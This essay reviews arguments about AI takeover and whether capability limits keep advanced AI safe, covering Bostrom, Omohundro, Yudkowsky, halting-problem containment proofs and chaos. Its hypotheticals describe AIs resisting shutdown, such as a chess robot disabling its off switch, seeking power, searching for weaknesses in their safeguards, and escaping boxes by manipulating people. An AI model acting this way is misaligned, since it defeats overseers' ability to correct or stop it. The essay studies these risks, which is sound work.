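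Governments can lose elections and wars, but the Nanny's rule would end only if it obeyed its instruction to hand over power. Temporary powers also tend to last. A commenter on Althaus's post cited Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed every year since. Goertzel says that if people still had no safe way forward after 200 years, they might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

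Its makers might also secretly program it to obey them alone. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected such an override might capture and torture them for the password. He puts more hope in an open, international and democratic project. Turchin worries about similar abuse in his own version, including officials using the system for private gain, and warns that centralised surveillance often fails to watch the people who run it. He suggests that making everyone's activities visible to everyone else might work better than a single headquarters. That would stop the people in charge from acting in secret, but everyone would lose their privacy.

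Goertzel says installing the Nanny would take either much closer cooperation between the leading governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. Turchin and colleagues think governments are unlikely to cooperate this closely unless an AI disaster frightens them into it. Acting alone might start a war, since a country that learned its rival was building an AI to take over the world might launch a nuclear strike to prevent it.

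### How little an unopposed power needs

A cap on intelligence makes the Nanny safe only if it keeps the Nanny below the level at which it could do irreversible harm. Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" suggests that this level could be very low. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter of his book on what a superintelligence could do, defines a set of capabilities as exceeding the threshold if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton has no opponents and is patient and careful about risks to its own survival or future, but it need not be kind.

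Bostrom thinks humanity's intelligence is already above the threshold, and that some narrower sets of skills would be too. With no enemies and plenty of time, even a fairly slow thinker can make many mistakes and still succeed. It could take a thousand years to build its first good starship, so long as it did not destroy itself in the meantime.

This strongly supports the claim that a superintelligence need not be omnipotent to be a threat. If ordinary human ability is enough to shape the long-term future when no one opposes it, an unopposed AI would not need unlimited power or perfect foresight to do the same.

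The condition that there are no opponents leaves out most of what makes a takeover difficult, so an AI would need far more capability to gain an unopposed position than to use one. An AI starting out today would face governments, armies, companies and other AIs, some of them looking for it. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) argues that the United States should threaten retaliation against any rival's destabilising AI project, especially one aimed at superintelligence, and should expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bostrom allows for this difficulty. He lists abilities that might help an AI take control, such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, but calls one a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

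Under Goertzel's plan, though, people would give the Nanny that position by connecting it to the cameras and robots and telling it to prevent the rise of any rival. An AI too weak to defeat humanity might then be able to decide humanity's future, and a mind as far above humans as humans are above apes would be well over the threshold. The state that owned Turchin's narrow AI would also be over the threshold, even if the AI itself remained below it.

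### Would a clever machine follow an absurd order?

So far the argument has assumed that a very powerful AI might pursue a badly worded goal to a terrible conclusion. Richard Loosemore, who works on AI, thinks this is incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he discusses a different nanny from Goertzel's, an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, whether they like it or not.

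Loosemore argues that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because many of its concepts are vague, new information can overturn its beliefs, and it often has to cut a line of reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was plainly the result of a design error, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this supposed attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In a longer version published in 2015, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore adds that such a machine would probably have ignored obvious evidence throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

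A commenter on the longer version replied that the machine's reasoning need not be mistaken. Suppose its programmers want it to be benevolent, but their written definition of benevolence, B001, is flawed and differs from what they had in mind, B002. A superintelligent machine could work this out and agree that the definition is flawed. But its goal is to maximise B001, so learning that its makers would have preferred B002 gives it no reason to switch unless it also has a goal that makes their preference matter. Similarly, a tax lawyer can understand exactly what legislators intended and still use a loophole in the law.

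Loosemore answered that this only repeated the position he had already refuted. He gave a more useful answer about what he calls checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why it would do that without checking first, since a machine that must ask before acting must also ask before rewiring anyone. He thinks the scenario works only because Yudkowsky implicitly puts efficiency above every other goal.

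This is a good reply to the rewiring story, and a machine with reliable checking code would be much safer. But its safety would come from that code, not from its intelligence, and the makers would have to get the code right before the machine became too powerful to correct.

Loosemore blames the alarming scenarios on an old style of AI built from explicit logical statements. He expected success to come from systems closer to the human brain, in which many weak constraints act together and no single goal dominates. Today's leading models are neural networks, so he predicted the technology more accurately than people who expected logic-based AI. Yet one of the scenarios he attacks involves a neural network. Yudkowsky imagined a network trained to recognise smiling human faces, which a powerful AI then uses as a measure of happiness, filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiles. Changing the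 style of AI does not by itself ensure that training produces the intended goal.

Loosemore also predicts that a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction in its own reasoning and redesign itself to remove it, making itself safer. It would need access to its own code and a willingness to change it. Goertzel's Nanny, however, would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, including any that its makers had got wrong.

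## The case against resting safety on a system's limits

Three years before Goertzel proposed inhibiting his Nanny from rewriting itself, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that such measures would probably fail. He made the argument in a March 2008 talk, which he later put online as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A system's makers could deny it access to its machine code or give it a strong distaste for changing itself. Omohundro expected a sufficiently capable system to look for a way around either measure if better software would help it achieve more of its goal, because neither measure removes that incentive. The same reasoning applies to a budget, a list of permissions or an off switch.

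### Why a chess robot might resist its off switch

Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess, which sounds harmless. He assumed only that the robot chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best, whether it runs on neural networks or on formal logic. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so if it can predict this and act on it, it has a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

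The strength of that reason depends on the robot's goal. Suppose the robot plays ten games a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. It can expect to play for about 100 days, or 1,000 games. If disabling the switch cut the daily chance to 0.1%, it could expect to play about 10,000 games. A robot built to play as many games as possible would therefore gain about 9,000 games by disabling the switch, while one built to play a single game tonight would only raise its chance of playing from 99% to 99.9%, which may not be worth the effort.

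More computing power and better software would help the first robot in the same way. The robot would also have a reason to keep its goal, since a later version that preferred draughts would play less chess. The abstract of *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies "drives" that will appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so Omohundro did not think them inevitable. He considered the argument obvious, and reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends while very smart people still disputed it.

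Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims file tax returns, for example, without feeling an urge to, because they want to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims.

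Bostrom adds conditions that popular versions of the argument often omit. Acquiring resources and intelligence takes effort, and an agent with good advisers may not need to become more intelligent itself. If an agent has strong rivals, they may already hold all the resources, or taking those resources may not be worth the effort. The argument is strongest for an agent with an open-ended goal and no serious opposition.

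His most damaging point for anyone who relies on limits is that an AI may behave well only because doing so serves its goal. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people for years because that is how it gets computers. If circumstances changed and it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. A good record under strict limits is therefore weak evidence of what the system would do without them.

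### Objections to the argument

A chess program searches through possible moves, and unplugging itself is never one of them. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems site, argues from this that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its makers defined, however much computing power they add. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it supports the case for Drexler's translator, which only turns one text into another. It is less reassuring about an agent that plans its work using files, websites and payments, because the space it searches already includes much of the world.

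The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attacks the thesis more generally in *Instrumental Convergence?*, using decision theory to work out what a rational agent with random desires would do. He concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent would promote its own survival or acquire resources. The answer depends heavily on how a model treats time. Money and computers are useful mainly for what they make possible later, which a model of one-off choices would miss. Developers also don't pick goals at random. They train systems to finish long and difficult jobs, for which staying switched on and having plenty of computing power are often useful.

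In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the inference that AI systems will seek power because it helps with many goals. The inference is incomplete. Most people would find a second house useful but never try to buy one, because of the price. To complete the inference, someone has to show that the system could gain power with little effort or risk, which depends on how capable it is and who would resist.

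### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their main claim, that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict what such an AI would ultimately want, but easier to predict what it would find useful. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website, they compare an AI that calculates digits of pi with one that fills the universe with diamond and one that keeps its own reward button pressed. All three could use factories, the first to build computers, the second to make diamonds and the third to produce defences for its button.

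Yudkowsky and Soares also extend the argument to systems whose goals are mostly modest. People want only so much oxygen, but many would keep improving the world for as long as it was easy, so they would never be fully satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that if even one of the many goals an AI picks up in training can never be fully met, the AI will have a use for all the remaining resources. This follows if none of its other goals holds it back. An AI might also have a strong aversion to taking what belongs to people, and the outcome would then depend on whether that aversion was stronger than the open-ended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current training methods can reliably instil such an aversion.

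*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* casts equal doubt on training an AI to do only a little. Even a lazy AI might build another that works hard, just as someone who hates work might be delighted to create a servant who works hard for ever. The paper predicts that training could produce an AI that talks and acts lazily, but that the laziness would not survive further training to the point where the AI could cure cancer. Its reason is that "achieve this" is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than "achieve this a bit, and build nothing that would achieve more". This prediction is a judgement based on past research on the problem.

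*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* argues that even a limit that holds perfectly has a drawback, because any output useful enough to change the world can also change it for the worse. An AI whose computers are buried in concrete is safe but useless. If the AI may instead talk to one engineer, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes but cannot fully understand them, the paper says it has in effect acquired Alice's arms and legs.

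This argument is persuasive for machinery that only the AI understands, but much less so for work that people can check without understanding how the AI produced it. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and the result doesn't depend on whether the proof's author was honest. Chemists can test a molecule for toxicity before anyone takes it, though a test covers only the effects they thought to look for. A limit therefore reduces safety more for some jobs than for others.

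### The omnipotence test

In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky argues that designers should stop relying on guesses about what an AI cannot do. For an agent meant to act in the real world, they should ask what would happen if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be catastrophic, they should treat that as a bug in the design, even if they are sure the situation will never arise.

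As an analogy, he imagines NASA finding that its rocket software would crash and blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up. The engineers would want to know what was wrong with the code even if the next alignment were a century away, because a fault that shows up in one strange case usually means that the programmers have mishandled something more general.

The test doesn't rely on a prediction that any AI will become omnipotent, just as the engineers don't expect the planets to line up during the flight. Davis's objection to the omnipotence assumption therefore doesn't apply to it. An AI could also pass without making good use of unlimited power, for example by noticing that something very odd had happened and shutting itself down.

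The travel assistant with the £2,000 prepaid card fails the test if it would empty the customers' savings accounts when given access to them, even though the card protects the savings for now. Yudkowsky recommends barriers like the card as a second line of defence in case the first fails, and these can be based on realistic estimates of what the AI can do. The first line should be an AI that does not look for a way to reach the savings at all. He considers the search itself a fault, even when everyone expects it to fail.

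One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is to list the plans an AI may use instead of those it may not. Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to touch savings accounts or sell customers' data, and next month a bank starts letting software take out loans in a customer's name. Loans are not on the firm's list, so the assistant may use them. If the firm had instead allowed it to pay only with the prepaid card, the assistant would not be permitted to take out loans until somebody approved them. Similarly, Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that pauses whenever it gains an ability that nobody has approved, because a pause button helps only if a programmer notices a sudden gain in ability and reacts in time.

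In the discussion below the article, a commenter called Paul considers whether an AI made of many interacting parts must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thinks this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and he doesn't expect a huge gap between the parts to open up unnoticed. Engineers can also say fairly precisely how large a gap is acceptable. The reply is that they should then build the AI to detect when one part gets too far ahead, and to restrain that part or shut down. Another reader points out that Paul had called a large gap unlikely but hadn't said it would be safe.

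Ordinary engineering practice supports Paul's position. A bridge rated for 40 tonnes would collapse under a million, and nobody considers that a design flaw. But engineers can weigh lorries, and lorries don't search for a bridge's weakest beam, as an advanced AI might search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Nobody has an equally good way to put an upper bound on what such an AI can do. The two positions are also closer than they look, because if engineers know the tolerable gap and can measure it, they can program the system to stop when it reaches that gap, though measuring it is the harder problem.

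The test is also difficult to apply to current systems. Nobody can give a model unlimited power to see what it does, and researchers do not yet understand large neural networks well enough to predict it. The test is more useful for rejecting designs that openly depend on an AI's weakness than for approving any particular model.

Yudkowsky's test leaves room for limited tasks. Arbital's *Limited AGI* accepts that an AI with small jobs may need only modest resources and abilities, which could make it safer. But gaining power helps at many points in a system's work, so its makers would have to remove the tendency to seek power everywhere. General abilities are also hard to separate. A general AI doesn't have one module for cars and another for planes, so its makers cannot simply make it brilliant with cars and poor with planes.

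### A program that checks other programs for harm

All these arguments concern what an AI would be likely to do. A separate argument comes from the mathematics of computing. In its best-known version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a perfect checker called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, which could describe the state of the world, Harm must work out whether running R on D would harm people. It must always finish, always be right and hurt no one in the process. A second program, Control, would block R if the answer was yes and let it run if the answer was no.

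They prove that nobody can write Harm, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof about Harm goes like this:

1. Choose any program T and input I, and suppose you want to know whether T ever stops when it runs on I.
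2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. The first runs T on I, sealed off from the world. The second carries out an action that definitely harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm reaches the second instruction and people get hurt. If T runs for ever, it never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Without running HaltHarm, give it to Harm. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it never does.
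5. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, Harm cannot exist.

Suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Harm could then decide whether this HaltHarm is dangerous only by settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians first discussed in 1742.

To extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and that at least one action available to it harms people. Predicting what it will do in every situation is then as hard as predicting what every program will do, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

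### What the theorem rules out

The proof is sound. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but most people need much less than that to contain one AI. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses this distinction when discussing Rice's theorem, a general result that Alfonseca and colleagues also use. Under the theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People can still prove things about particular programs, such as that a program whose only instruction is "print 7" will stop.

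The argument from the halting problem depends heavily on the assumption that the system can take harmful actions, and a capability limit is an attempt to make that assumption false. A web browser runs programs from any website, and some of them may loop forever. Its designers give those programs no instruction for deleting the files on your computer, rather than trying to predict which programs will loop. If the browser has no bugs, this protects the files whatever the programs do. It is much less clear whether a useful superintelligence could have no harmful action available, for the reason that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Alice, and the halting problem doesn't settle that question.

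A checker can also avoid the theorem if it is allowed to reject programs it cannot judge. Suppose it approves a program only when it finds a proof, within an hour, that the program is harmless, and rejects all others. If its definition of harm is right and its reasoning is sound, it will never approve a harmful program. The theorem implies that it must reject some harmless ones. Programmers already accept this kind of mistake from the compiler for the Java language, which translates programs into a form the machine can run. It rejects any program in which it cannot establish that each variable has a value before its first use, even though some of those programs would have run correctly.

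Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this, noting that engineers verify restricted programs in fields such as train scheduling and that people use billions of unproved programs on their phones without disaster. They say that even the best practical checker would have a small error rate, though a checker that is allowed to refuse programs can err only on the side of caution. They also doubt that restricted programs could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The theorem does not establish this claim about usefulness, and Drexler would answer it by dividing the work.

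Fox goes further and disputes that the general question is undecidable. Two machines might give identical answers while one briefly writes a secret into its memory and then erases it, and Fox would call only the machine that doesn't do this contained. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on a machine's inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to containment in this sense, and he considers the question open. But he agrees that the theorem applies if containment means only that a machine's outputs never harm anyone, as Alfonseca's group defines it.

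*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general method can check whether an arbitrary AI is safe. It proposes building an AI from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that preserve their safety. Failing that, it proposes a "judge" program that examines each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that is certain to finish running, provided that the judge is right about what counts as acceptable. A firm could give the judge an exact rule against spending more than £2,000, but nobody knows how to write one against harming anyone.

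Checking every possible input in advance is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A 20-bit input has about a million possible values, while a 300-bit input, roughly 37 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agents add another difficulty. Even if a language model is certain to finish each answer, an agent runs it in a loop that might never end, and a judge that approves each answer has not approved their combined effect. Melo's group proposes using a counter to force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The group's paper later appeared in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). That title could mislead, because the group says that halting makes alignment possible to check but does not make a system aligned.

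The newest argument of this kind concerns AIs that change themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people might certify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a certified system will still be safe after its next change to itself. He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

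This result also concerns a method that has to work in every case. The makers could refuse any change that came without a proof of safety, though they would lose some good changes. The program that checked the proofs could be far simpler than the AI that wrote them. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, and concludes that only a "narrow" AI can have a lasting certificate. But he counts open-ended self-modification as part of what makes an AI general. By that definition, a system that outperformed people at everything but had fixed code would be narrow, and many defenders of limits want to build such a system.

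## How much power and foresight intelligence gives

Davis thinks that guarding a power grid against an AI is much like guarding it against a human saboteur. Yudkowsky doesn't want the safety of a design to depend on anyone's guess about what an AI cannot do. They disagree largely about how much a system gains by being more intelligent. The sceptical case starts with three assumptions that Davis finds in Bostrom's book.

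### Three assumptions about intelligence

Davis first disputes the idea that intelligence is a single quantity with a definite value and almost no upper limit. In Bostrom's equation for the growth of a machine's intelligence, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving the machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine does this work itself, any gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. A machine whose intelligence doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as intelligent after a year.

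Davis objects that the argument for such a rapid rise depends heavily on treating intelligence as one number. People can measure a computer's speed and memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence. He gives speed the least weight, because a machine that runs ten times slower can do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

Davis also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might have the kind of power over people that people have over mice, as Bostrom suggests, or it might be like an elephant, whose far bigger brain gives it no great power over mice.

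The remaining assumption is that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. In Bostrom's scenarios, as Davis reads them, the machine soon has technology and powers of manipulation far beyond anything that exists, and it easily outwits eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved. Davis sees the same assumption in Bostrom's hopeful passages, where a superintelligence almost eliminates the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

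### What survives the reply

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered that Bostrom claims less than this. According to MIRI, he calls his equations "intended for illustration only", notes that physical limits would end the growth, and treats the single number as a simplification. He writes that even if someone showed that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might just have a bundle of tricks for solving test questions. He also never says that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. People's power is limited in important ways, yet they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over people.

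MIRI thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion also works without a single scale of intelligence. It borrows a version from the philosopher David Chalmers, who replaces intelligence with programming ability and expects other kinds of reasoning to improve along with it. MIRI accepts that this version leaves several questions open, including whether the improvement would keep stalling and whether abilities such as strategy would lag far behind programming.

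MIRI has a good answer to Davis on speed. Bostrom estimates that a machine could run at least a million times faster than a brain. A group of AI scientists with no advantage except that speed could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, or 2,700 years in a day. Davis is right that slower thinkers would eventually reach the same results, but a faster rival would usually act before they did.

The power this speed would bring depends on what else the work requires. A drug project might take five years of thought and five years of laboratory work and trials. Thinking a million times faster would cut the first part to under three minutes, but the project would still take five years, half the original time. The AI could do better by finding ways to learn more from fewer trials, and it would do far better in mathematics or programming, where most of the work happens inside a computer. MIRI concedes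 the general point, giving the example of a discovery that requires a particle accelerator, which someone would first have to build.

In *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a third writer goes through Davis's review point by point. The writer agrees that Bostrom should have examined models in which intelligence has many dimensions, but would still expect a fast rise unless some necessary ability hit a bottleneck. The writer also notes that Davis never explains why the idea of near-omnipotence is wrong. The post imagines a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and the writer expects that company to take over the world unless the potion leaks or a rival buys it. That condition is important because an advantage doesn't give anyone control if everyone soon shares it.

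Davis mostly misreads Bostrom when he accuses him of assuming infinite intelligence and omnipotence. His objection to treating intelligence as a single number still stands, because the speed of a machine's rise could depend on whichever necessary ability improves most slowly. His doubt about how much power intelligence gives also partly stands. MIRI shows that a machine's advantages could be much larger than an elephant's over a mouse, but not how much power they would give it against organised opposition.

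The comparison with chimpanzees is also less clear than it looks. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people's ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. If Barak and Edelman are right, people who use AI tools will keep gaining power too. But copies of an AI can also share what they learn, perhaps much more completely than people can, so this explanation of human success doesn't clearly favour humans over AI.

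### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The limits on knowledge are easier to prove than the limits on power. In a calculation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger uses a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next. A ball bounces between them without friction, so anyone who knew exactly where it started could work out its path with a ruler and compass.

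Nobody knows exactly where it started. Picture two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance *d* apart, that hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is about *d*/*R* for a nearly head-on hit, where *R* is the disk's radius, and larger for a glancing one. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. After they cross the gap *L* to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

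(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = (2 × 5 / 2) × *d* = 5*d*.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Smallest possible error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. More thought doesn't help, because the error comes from measuring the ball, not from the calculation. The error grows about fivefold with each bounce, so measuring the ball 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by between eight and nine. Even this improvement stops at about the size of an atom, where quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain if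 its position is more certain.

Because small errors grow in this way, the game is chaotic, like the weather. Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which an AI in a sealed room says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that, because the chain would pass through something chaotic long before the end. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

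Chaos may also protect people from manipulation that relies on simulating them. Some activity in the brain is chaotic, with errors growing in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. If an AI rehearsed a conversation on a simulated person and then used the words that worked, the real person might react differently. But con artists manipulate people without simulating them, and the argument from chaos doesn't apply to such ordinary methods. AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective brainwashing people have done to each other to get a sense of how effective manipulation can be, though it had not yet done so.

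### Acting without knowing

Professional pinball players are much better than beginners, although they can't predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces either. As Heninger explains, they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that earns many points and returns the ball to them. They spend as little time as possible in the part of the table where skill doesn't help.

A capable planner could prepare for events it can't predict. A shipping company can't know in March whether a storm will hit in October, but it can keep a spare vessel and choose contracts that allow for delays. An AI asked to produce a plan would likewise have good reason to prefer one that works under most conditions to one that depends on a specific event it can't predict.

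Planners can also correct their course as they go. Drivers stay in their lanes by making small adjustments, without predicting each gust of wind. Chaos can even help, because a small push at the right moment has large effects later. But new errors keep growing, so the AI must be able to keep observing the system and acting on it. Limiting its access therefore constrains it somewhat, since an AI that loses its connection can no longer make corrections. Opponents can also push back, and those with faster or closer control may cancel the AI's actions.

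In a contest, an AI would only need to predict better than its rivals. Suppose one pinball player can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and another can measure it 1,000 times more finely. By the fourth bounce, the first player can no longer predict where the ball will be. The second player's error can still be as small as 1.6 mm after six bounces, but by the eighth neither player can predict the ball's position. The better instruments give a decisive advantage for a few bounces and almost none after that, so their value depends on whether the game is decided during those bounces.

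### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

Barak and Edelman separate jobs whose results people can judge on completion, such as software or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can properly assess until they have played out over years. They expect AI to become far better than people at the first kind of work. For long-term strategy they expect diminishing returns, because the world is too chaotic and too many people react to one another. They think that past some horizon a brilliant analyst does no better than someone with a good rule of thumb, and that the most important contests last longer than that.

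Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers. Since both have superhuman engineers, the first firm can gain an advantage only from better long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. They apply the same reasoning to a takeover by an AI with its own long-term goals. It would face people equipped with AI that had only short-term goals, so Barak and Edelman doubt that it would have an overwhelming advantage. They therefore don't expect "a unitary nigh-omnipotent AI system" that pursues long-term goals by itself.

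Barak and Edelman draw some of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Male doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if success in leadership depended mainly on processing information, top executives should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, roughly three standard deviations above average.

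Another explanation from AI Impacts is that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for something else they need, such as charisma. It also notes that good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use. Chaos makes extra intelligence less valuable but not worthless, so the AI's advantage might be smaller than people expect and still be far from zero. The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they only compare men within the ordinary human range of ability.

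Chess is a discouraging precedent for the idea that humans with AI tools can keep up with AI alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, and presume that the human would now add nothing. Chess has no hidden information or random events, so it is close to the best case for a machine. Still, it shows that people can stop being useful to a team without anyone planning it.

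A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, while their argument has to cover all of them. The AI may not even need a long-range strategy, since an attack on computer networks could be over in days, well within the period where better analysis helps. Barak and Edelman respond to the threat of hacking by suggesting that people could use AI to write much more software with mathematical proofs of its security. The proposal is sensible, but it helps only if defenders install that software before the attack and can trust the AI that helped them write it.

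### Has AI moved the limit on weather forecasts?

For more than half a century, meteorologists have thought that chaos prevents useful forecasts of a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim challenged this in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather.

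Researchers ran the weather model GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, using the best available record of the atmosphere. They compared the forecasts with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such records, and they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. In another set of 61 forecasts, which the researchers optimised over 32 days with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

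The method that appears to double the limit uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding such conditions in time for a real forecast. At four days, the corrections to the starting conditions reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in a second model, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that they were partly compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

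A follow-up supports that suspicion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) went back to 36 starting times and compared two kinds of correction. Adjusting the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%, and adjusting the model's weights instead reduced it by 76%. Since the two work about equally well, a better forecast doesn't show whether the new starting conditions are closer to the truth. Letting the weights change from one forecast day to the next reduced the error by 87%, but with a greater risk of fitting chance features of a single ten-day period. Vonich and Hakim say this makes them less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit in the atmosphere itself.

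How far ahead weather can be forecast is therefore less certain than it was, and the limit may be longer than two weeks. But nothing in the work suggests that there is no limit. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and small differences in its starting conditions double in about a day.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Politics and business are harder to study than pinball because nobody has equations for them. Forecasting contests give some idea of how much extra intelligence helps in these areas. They usually score forecasters on the gap between the probability they gave and what happened. On the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

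ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026 the gap had largely closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often concern unusual single events.

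The superforecasters' forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that runs the Superforecasters, objects that AI systems, which keep improving, have caught up only with the superforecasters' performance in 2024.

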